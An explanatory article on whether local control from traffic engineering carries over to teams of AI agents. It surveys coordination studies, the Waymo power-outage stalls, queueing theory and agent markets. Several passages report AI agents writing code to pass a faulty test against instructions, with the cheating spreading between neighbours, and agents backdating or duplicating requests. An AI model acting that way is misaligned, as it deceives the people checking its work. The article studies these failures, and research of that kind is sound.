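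Direct messages didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81 per cent of the time without them and 70 per cent with them. Both groups could read shared patient notes, so the teams without direct messages still exchanged some information.

A coordinator has all the information, full authority and responsibility for every user, so its advantage alone does not show which of these the team lacked. The remedies are better evidence. In the software release, Opus 5 agents with no leader reached about 97 per cent of the best possible value when they knew the release manager's order of priority. They still served separate users, so most of the gap there came from not knowing whose work mattered most.

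In the clinic, the Opus 5 team's success rose from 71 to 95 per cent when it was instructed to find a same-day appointment, use information from other callers and book before ending the call. The coordinator reached 84 per cent, but without those instructions. In group orders, the researchers reran Opus 5 orders that had failed, this time blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. Of these reruns, 73 per cent honoured the request, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the block.

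### Nine agents with the same goal

Agents with a common goal can also do worse together than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which one copy was the manager and the other eight each wrote one part of a program. The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

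The agents had two goals they could not both meet. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and cost at most 1,000 dollars per patient. Treatment cost 4,000 dollars and discharge 500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would bring the average to 1,445 dollars. The researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

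With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. In a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the others. An engineer could not have predicted the team's behaviour from tests of one agent or from a team's results on another task.

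Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Every agent could run the whole program, but its task and its authority to change other parts were local. Agents in teams tested the program less often, found harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Across all models, the single agent's catch rate was 24 points higher than the team's, and accounting for these three behaviours cut the difference to 4 points.

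That analysis may overstate the link, because the language model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome. The link was also weaker in the recommendation task, where it held consistently for only one model.

| Remedy | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's parts, even with instructions to look for safety problems | Unreliable |
| All eight programmers share responsibility for the safety of the whole | Unreliable |
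| Group chat | Partial improvement with two of the stronger models |
| A written safety specification for everyone | Modest, inconsistent improvement |
| One programmer has responsibility for the whole and may change any part | Worked with three of the five models |
| The specification and the responsible programmer together | Matched the single agent most reliably |

The combined remedy also worked best on news recommendations, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

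### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

Agents can also copy each other's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Working alone, 7 per cent of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna did so. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a cheat listed as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

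An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheats in the record also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw only the code of six neighbours. Each network contained one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among the rest, the share that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, while those without one did so 2 per cent of the time. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12 per cent cheated after the same three rounds.

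Agents had an especially strong incentive to copy, because honest code never passed and they could see a neighbour's cheat that did. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In the team experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Driverless cars at dark signals

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across about a third of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of driverless taxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo, which runs the taxis, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

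A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that the cars wait in place for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. There were few problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

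The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that one car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes one 53-minute wait on hold.

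Waymo acknowledges that each car's caution added to the congestion, but it blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the dark signals. The company has an interest in that explanation, though losing so many signals would probably have jammed the streets anyway. No published figure separates the two causes.

The cars contributed to the jam because they all shared one queue for help from remote workers. Suppose the workers can answer 300 requests an hour and 360 arrive. After an hour, 60 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach the front. Asking before crossing is sensible when one signal fails, but when hundreds fail together, the cars block traffic while they wait for the same workers.

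Each Waymo car knew little about the wider outage and relied on central approval for doubtful crossings, which became the bottleneck. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the company can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals can cross without asking.

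## Does the lesson from traffic signals apply to AI agents?

A company that runs hundreds of AI agents might take max pressure as a reason not to coordinate them. The argument would have two premises:

1. Local control worked for a whole traffic network because the network had certain features.
2. The company's deployment of AI agents has the same features.

If both premises are true, local objectives should be enough for the agents too. Decades of theorems and simulations address the first premise. The second depends on the deployment, and researchers have tested only parts of it.

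### What the traffic guarantee depended on

The max pressure proof works because the change in congestion splits into one term per intersection, which each controller can maximize on its own. The proof assumes a traffic model with six features that matter here. The table gives an example of what can go wrong on the roads when one is missing.

| Feature | Example of failure without it |
|---|---|
| Controllers can measure the state, which consists of queues | A controller with outdated turning ratios gives green to the wrong street |
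| Each objective counts the burden on neighbours | Two signals that each clear their own queues first make the pair unstable |
| Effects pass only between known neighbours | A queue on full roads delays drivers several streets away |
| Demand is within capacity | Extra demand on one street cuts the total traffic served |
| Storage is ample | Four full roads around a block lock completely |
| Those being served do not adapt | Drivers change route, and max pressure loses capacity that the roads have |

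The list is incomplete, because the crossing that lost five seconds at every change of phase had all six features and its queues still grew under plain max pressure. An agent that switches between tasks may also lose time reloading its files and notes.

If a deployment lacks a feature that the proof relies on, the proof no longer applies, but local control may still work. For example, the max pressure theorem doesn't cover drivers who change route, but P0, another local rule, can cope with them. The traffic results therefore leave open whether local control would work in such a deployment, and the company needs to test its own agents.

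The conclusion is also weaker than it seems, because the theorem bounds only the average queue. A driver can wait 45 minutes in a network that meets this standard. An equivalent guarantee for agents would keep work from piling up forever, but it would not ensure that the work is correct or honest. The theorem's objective is also not purely local, because it penalizes each controller for lengthening queues at neighboring intersections, so an agent instructed to clear its own backlog is more like the signals that failed.

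### Agents that hand work to each other

The closest match to a road network is a group of agents that belong to one company and pass work to one another. One agent might plan a program, another write it and a third check it. The company's software stores the waiting tasks, so it can count each agent's backlog without relying on the agent to report it.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, built a rule of this kind and tested it. Each agent holds separate queues for different types of task, such as algebra or law, and can either do a task or forward it to a neighbour. The score for forwarding a task from agent $i$ to agent $j$ is

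$$R_{i\to j} = B_i - B_j + V\,(q_j - q_i),$$

where $B$ is an agent's backlog, including tasks in progress, and $q$ is the share of such tasks it has got right in the past. The setting $V$ determines how much skill counts against backlog. The agent forwards the task to the neighbour with the highest score if that score is above 1. Ordinary code makes this choice, with no extra calls to a language model.

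Suppose agent A has 30 tasks and gets 70 per cent right, while agent B has 5 tasks and gets 10 per cent right. With $V=0$, the score for sending a task from A to B is 25, so A forwards it. With $V=80$, the score is $25-48=-23$, and A keeps its tasks until its backlog exceeds B's by more than 49.

In the main test with mixed agents, the three agents ran small language models from different families, and one was much better at mathematics than another. Routing by backlog alone spread the answers about evenly, and 44 per cent were right. With $V=80$, the strongest agent gave 99 per cent of the answers, and 74 per cent were right. A mixed group of seven agents routed by backlog alone scored 40 per cent, while the strongest model scored 66 per cent on its own. Traffic signals don't have this problem, because any green light moves a vehicle equally well.

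Huang and colleagues also report 4.7 to 22.7 times the throughput of another decentralized system. Doing tasks in parallel may explain the whole gain, because that system handled one task at a time while three of their agents could handle 27 at once. They did not compare their rule with a central dispatcher. Each run ended when a fixed set of tasks was finished, so the experiment does not show whether queues stay bounded when work keeps arriving.

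Theory fills part of this gap. In *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2025) proved that queues in a network of language-model servers stay bounded if work flows one way and each server has spare capacity, stays busy while work is waiting, and takes tasks in roughly the order they arrive. This holds even when a task splits into parallel parts that later rejoin. Under these conditions, agents can keep queues bounded without knowing the length of the next queue.

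Loops between servers can cause the same failure as in the two-station example. Dai and colleagues simulated a shop with two servers, one for product searches and one for communication with customers. Searches needed a short step on the first server and then a long one on the second, while complaints needed a short step on the second and then a long one on the first. Both servers gave priority to long steps. At 90 per cent load the backlog grew without limit, and it stopped growing when short steps got priority instead. Long steps took up about 81 per cent of each server's time, so the formula from the two-station example implies that a backlog would roughly quadruple at each handover. Dai and colleagues advise companies to avoid loops between servers. They suggest that rules like max pressure could be adapted for networks that need loops, but they did not test one.

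Agents that check each other's work create loops almost by definition. If $d$ new tasks arrive per hour and the checker returns a share $p$ of everything it sees, the agent that writes the code has to handle

$$f = \frac{d}{1-p}$$

tasks per hour. With 60 new tasks and a quarter returned, that is 80. If the checker returns half, it is 120. Max pressure can allow for this as long as $p$ stays the same, because $p$ is simply a turning ratio. But the ratio may depend on how the work is shared out. An agent that has never seen a project will probably make more mistakes on it than one that already has the relevant files open.

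Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026) model this in *Augmented Backpressure for Decentralized Management of Agentic Networks*. In their model, the chance that a task creates follow-up work depends on what the worker has in memory, and their version of pressure subtracts the queues that the worker is likely to create given that memory. They also show that a rule based only on queues can keep every visible queue bounded while stored material grows without limit. They prove a guarantee for a version of their own rule that plans over many time steps. The practical version looks one step ahead, and it keeps the guarantee only if its choices never fall too far short of those of the many-step version.

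For a chain of agents, the second premise therefore holds well enough to justify a local rule for where tasks go, but not for how an agent does a task. The agents that copied a teammate's cheat, and the team whose program missed sepsis cases, had no trouble with queues. An agent that has to shorten its backlog can do so by handing in poor work. Huang and colleagues measured success rates with verified answers before the test and then kept those rates fixed, so their router would not have detected a later decline in an agent's work.

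### Agents that compete for one service

Now suppose thousands of people each have an agent, and all the agents use the same computing cluster or booking system. Each agent serves one user, chooses where to send its requests, and adapts to what it observes. Its objective doesn't include the delay it causes for others. This case lacks two of the six features.

*Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) analyzes how much is lost when queues act selfishly in a simple model. In each round, every queue sends its oldest job to a server of its choice. Each server attempts one of the jobs it receives, succeeds with a fixed probability, and returns the others. The queues learn from experience, so over time each does about as well as if it had always used the one server that was best for it. A central planner could keep the queues from growing without limit exactly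 when, for every number $k$, the $k$ best servers can together complete more jobs on average than the $k$ busiest queues receive.

They proved that selfish queues also stay bounded if a planner could have handled twice as many jobs and each server picks the oldest job it receives. No smaller factor guarantees this. If a planner could handle up to 1,000 jobs a minute with a set of servers, selfish queues are therefore guaranteed to stay bounded only up to 500. The follow-up *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (2020) showed that the factor falls to about 1.58 if queues choose for their long-run success, which raises the limit to about 630.

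The priority for older jobs is essential. If servers pick at random, the spare capacity factor needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of queues, so no fixed factor is enough. Queues with little work can crowd the best servers and leave a busy queue with too small a share. When the oldest job goes first, a queue with newer jobs usually has to wait at the best server and does better at a slower one. The service changes what each agent gains from its choice without telling any agent which server to use. P0 similarly changes drivers' incentives by making them wait on the short route.

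Today's agents probably do not meet the theorem's assumption about learning. In the two-road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, nearly all the agents that received the shared warning kept to the crowded road, apparently because they made the same wrong forecast of what the others would do. Traffic signals cannot make this mistake because they do not model each other.

In further runs of the same experiment, the researchers replaced the warning on day 31 with the previous day's travel times. On the first day nearly every agent changed road, so the crowding just moved elsewhere. But between days 36 and 50 the average trip took 67 to 74 minutes, compared with 92 before the change. This suggests that an operator may be able to get agents out of a bad pattern by changing only the information they receive, though the result covers one small model and one game.

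Agents can also misrepresent what they need. If a service handles the oldest job first, an agent gains by backdating its request, so the service should record the time itself. Agents can send duplicate requests too, whereas a car can queue in only one place at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. The restaurants would appear fully booked but have empty tables.

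### Prices and honest mistakes

Economists would usually solve this with prices. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) shows why this is attractive for AI agents. Suppose a cheap agent and an expensive agent each know whether they can do a task. If they bid for it and are paid only for success, the cheapest capable agent wins, and nobody is paid for a task that neither can do. This is never worse than always using the same agent or paying both to try, and the buyer does not need to know what either agent can do.

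However, the agents have to know how likely they are to succeed. Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models, all from 2025, to estimate their chance of fixing each of 93 software bugs. They turned the estimates into bids and simulated auctions in which one model at a time faced a randomly drawn maximum price of up to one dollar. The three models in the table each fixed 80.6 per cent of the bugs.

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Auctions won |
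|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9 per cent | 84.6 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5 per cent | 28.2 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2 per cent | 5.4 per cent |

A model that won and then failed paid a penalty of two dollars. With a stated chance of success $p$ and a token cost $c$, both in the same terms as the auction, the break-even bid in dollars was

$$b = \frac{c + 2(1-p)}{p}.$$

Even with free tokens, an agent that estimates its chance of success at 63.2 per cent has to bid 1.16 dollars, which is more than any buyer in the simulation would pay. At its true success rate, it could have bid 48 cents. The more confident model was equally skilled but won sixteen times as often.

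The auction rewarded honest bids, so the models had no incentive to misreport. Giving each model a summary of its past results improved its estimates, but only reduced the average shortfall from the profit possible with perfect knowledge from 24 to 23 cents per task. Newer models may estimate their own performance better, but until someone shows that they do, bids are a worse measurement than a count of waiting vehicles.

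The problem is harder when agents gain by lying. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) considers marketplaces where the platform sees only noisy, biased complaints. Penalties that would deter a rational cheat may not affect a language model whose behaviour depends on the wording of its instructions. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), some models were easier to manipulate than others, and differences in performance between models grew as the market became more complex.

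### Agents with different goals and no shared queue

The analogy is weakest for the third deployment, in which personal assistants, purchasing agents and trading agents act for different people with open-ended instructions. The max pressure proof tracks the sum of squared queues, which an engineer can calculate and everyone would like to be lower. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have no such number in common, since a lower price helps one user and hurts the other. Someone would first have to decide how much each user's interests count, which no sensor can measure. The difference reward has the same problem because it needs a network objective.

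Unlike traffic signals, or the drivers waiting at them, AI agents can talk and make deals. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two assistants that want the same holiday rental on the same dates. One gives way and receives payment in a currency for agents, which it can spend on a request that matters more to its user.

Deals can fail even between capable agents that serve their users faithfully. Suppose a seller's agent offers an item worth 50 dollars to its owner. The buyer would pay either 60 or 100, and the seller's agent thinks both equally likely. Asking for 100 succeeds half the time and gains 25 dollars on average, while asking for 60 always succeeds but gains only 10. The agent therefore asks for 100 and half the time loses a sale that would have benefited both sides. The buyer's agent could say that its limit is 60,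 but an agent with a limit of 100 would say the same. Hammond and colleagues point out that such failures come from incentives, so better AI would not remove them by default.

They divide failures among AI agents into three kinds and argue that aligning each agent with its own user's wishes is not enough to prevent any of them. Agents may fail to coordinate although they want the same thing, fail to cooperate because they want different things, or cooperate when the public would prefer them to compete.

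In one driving experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, even though each agent correctly followed its own rule. Two copies without this training failed in only 2.

The third kind reverses the lesson from traffic, because shoppers do better when competing shops don't take each other into account as neighbouring signals should. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. The algorithms succeeded by each station's local objective. Profit margins rose by 28 per cent where there were two competitors, and by 9 per cent on average wherever there was any competition, which suggests that the algorithms had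 learned not to undercut each other.

Effects can also spread far beyond known neighbours. Hammond and colleagues describe simulations in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through as many as a million connected agents. In a small experiment of their own, one model repeatedly rewrote news articles in different styles, and its accuracy on factual questions about them fell from 96 per cent to below 60 per cent after eight rewrites. Agents pass errors directly to one another, whereas a traffic signal's errors reach the next intersection only as a longer queue. Both results come from models that are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

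Agents' objectives also change, unlike a signal's fixed rule. In another study they cite, agents played a sharing game in which successful strategies passed from one generation to the next. Cooperation stayed between about 80 and 90 per cent among Claude agents, but among GPT-4 agents it started at around 70 per cent and declined. A company that keeps the agents with the best individual results applies a similar selection pressure, whether or not it means to.

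### Incentives, coordinators and monitoring

People who accept that the analogy has limits still disagree about what to do. Some would design the incentives well and then leave the agents alone. Their best argument is that the knowledge needed to assign work is scattered among the agents, and a central planner would never have it all. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) applies this idea by having agents bid for each step of a longer piece of reasoning, with no planner that knows their costs.

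The evidence so far only partly supports this position. A theorem shows that age priority works for ideal learners, and auctions work if agents can judge themselves. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) leaves open whether the proved properties of such rules hold when language models make the choices. Tomašev and colleagues favour markets, but they want safeguards in place beforehand because agents may trade too fast for people to step in. They also want a separate currency to keep a crash among agents from spreading. Their cautionary example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American shares lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms made it worse, although later studies cited by Hammond and colleagues concluded that they did not start it.

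Others would keep a coordinator. In the tests of one agent per user, a single coordinator usually outperformed the team, and software for running agents has begun to combine central and local control. *Nalar* (2026) lets each part of the system make quick local decisions while a global controller periodically revises priorities and the division of resources. SCATS divides its work in roughly the same way. A central controller can become a bottleneck, as Waymo found when its cars all requested help at once, and it also needs access to information that agents' owners may want to keep private.

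Limiting entry requires much less information. Perimeter control needs only a count of the vehicles inside a district, and a cap on simultaneous requests needs only a count of requests. Johnson argues that the most important number, the ratio of capacity to agents, is known before anyone deploys the agents. The cap would have to apply to each user, since a user can run any number of agents. It would also create a queue, and somebody would have to decide who waits. No experiment described here has tested this kind of cap on AI agents, so the case for it rests on evidence from traffic.

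The third position is to monitor the whole system. Hammond and colleagues observe that an AI system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm in the wider system, so tests of single agents will miss some failures. They recommend testing agents in groups, tracking which systems depend on the same underlying model, and introducing updates gradually. Ezaki and colleagues would add a report on who fares worse, because the average trip in their mixed groups hid a large gap between people and agents.

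Monitoring helps only if somebody can act on the results. Within one company's chain of agents, the operator can stop an agent or change the routing rule. Tomašev and colleagues note that in an open market, perhaps no one can see the state of the whole system, let alone control it. Hammond and colleagues therefore propose shared infrastructure, including identifiers for agents and ways to undo what an agent has done. Traffic engineers never needed either, because a city owns all its signals and knows where they are.
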